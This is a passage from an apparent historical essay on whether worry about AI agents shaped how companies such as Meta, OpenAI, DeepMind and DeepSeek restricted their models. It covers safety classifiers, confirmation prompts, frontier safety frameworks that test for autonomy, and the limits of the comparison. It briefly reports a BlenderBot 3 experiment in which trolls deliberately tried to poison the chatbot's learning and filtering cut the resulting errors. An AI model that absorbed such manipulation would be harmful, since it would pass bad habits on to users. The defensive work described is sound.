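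Meta did take precautions with BlenderBot 3. To protect people from offensive talk, a separate classifier checked both the user's messages and the chatbot's replies, and if it found a problem, the chatbot changed the subject. Shuster and colleagues wanted the chatbot to learn from the public, so they also prepared for people who would deliberately teach it bad habits. In an experiment where half of the users were trolls, ordinary training led to errors 31% of the time, and filtering out suspicious users and messages reduced this to 12%.

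What a model may do without asking depends heavily on who runs it. OpenAI was able to make Operator pause for confirmation because it controlled the whole product. Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot let people download their models, so whoever runs one sets its permissions. Companies that are behind can win users by giving models away, so this difference is weak evidence about how worried the developers were.

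The difference is clearer in the rules companies published for testing whether their models posed catastrophic dangers. Anthropic published its first set in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, Google DeepMind in May 2024 and Meta in February 2025. The first three included tests of how well a model could act on its own. Meta's rules covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not autonomy. DeepSeek added a safety assessment to its R1 paper when *Nature* published it in September 2025, eight months after the model became available to download.

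Here the companies with closer links to the debate did act earlier, and they treated agency itself as a danger. We would expect this if worry about AI risk affected the limits on their systems. But their behavior can't be traced to the tool/agent argument in particular, because someone who had read only Yudkowsky or Bostrom would want the same tests. Governments also played a part, since companies had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such rules.

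### How far the comparison can be trusted

The two groups overlapped. Google had owned DeepMind since 2014, and the LaMDA team thanked Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders, and David Luan, who had previously run engineering at OpenAI. The teams also read each other's papers, and both Google and Meta cited WebGPT. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, so the two groups can't be compared after that date.

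The later cases are less useful because developers could copy earlier products. ChatGPT showed that a chat assistant could attract an enormous audience, so a company's decision to build one in 2023 is little evidence of what it would have done without that example. Before DeepSeek released R1, it had seen OpenAI sell a reasoning model. The comparison therefore depends mostly on a handful of systems from before November 2022, and their makers differed in much more than what they had read. For example, DeepMind wanted to build AGI, while Meta ran messaging services.

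Motives are even harder to compare, because companies seldom describe in their papers the options they rejected. Tallinn, who knew several of the founders, complained in 2023 that they were concerned in private but reluctant to do anything about it in public. If private concern led a laboratory to drop a plan for an agent, outsiders might never hear of it.

The comparison also leaves out anyone the debate persuaded not to build advanced AI. Some of the people most convinced that agents were dangerous went into research, grant-making or campaigning instead. The founders in the table had heard the warnings, or could have, and decided to go ahead.
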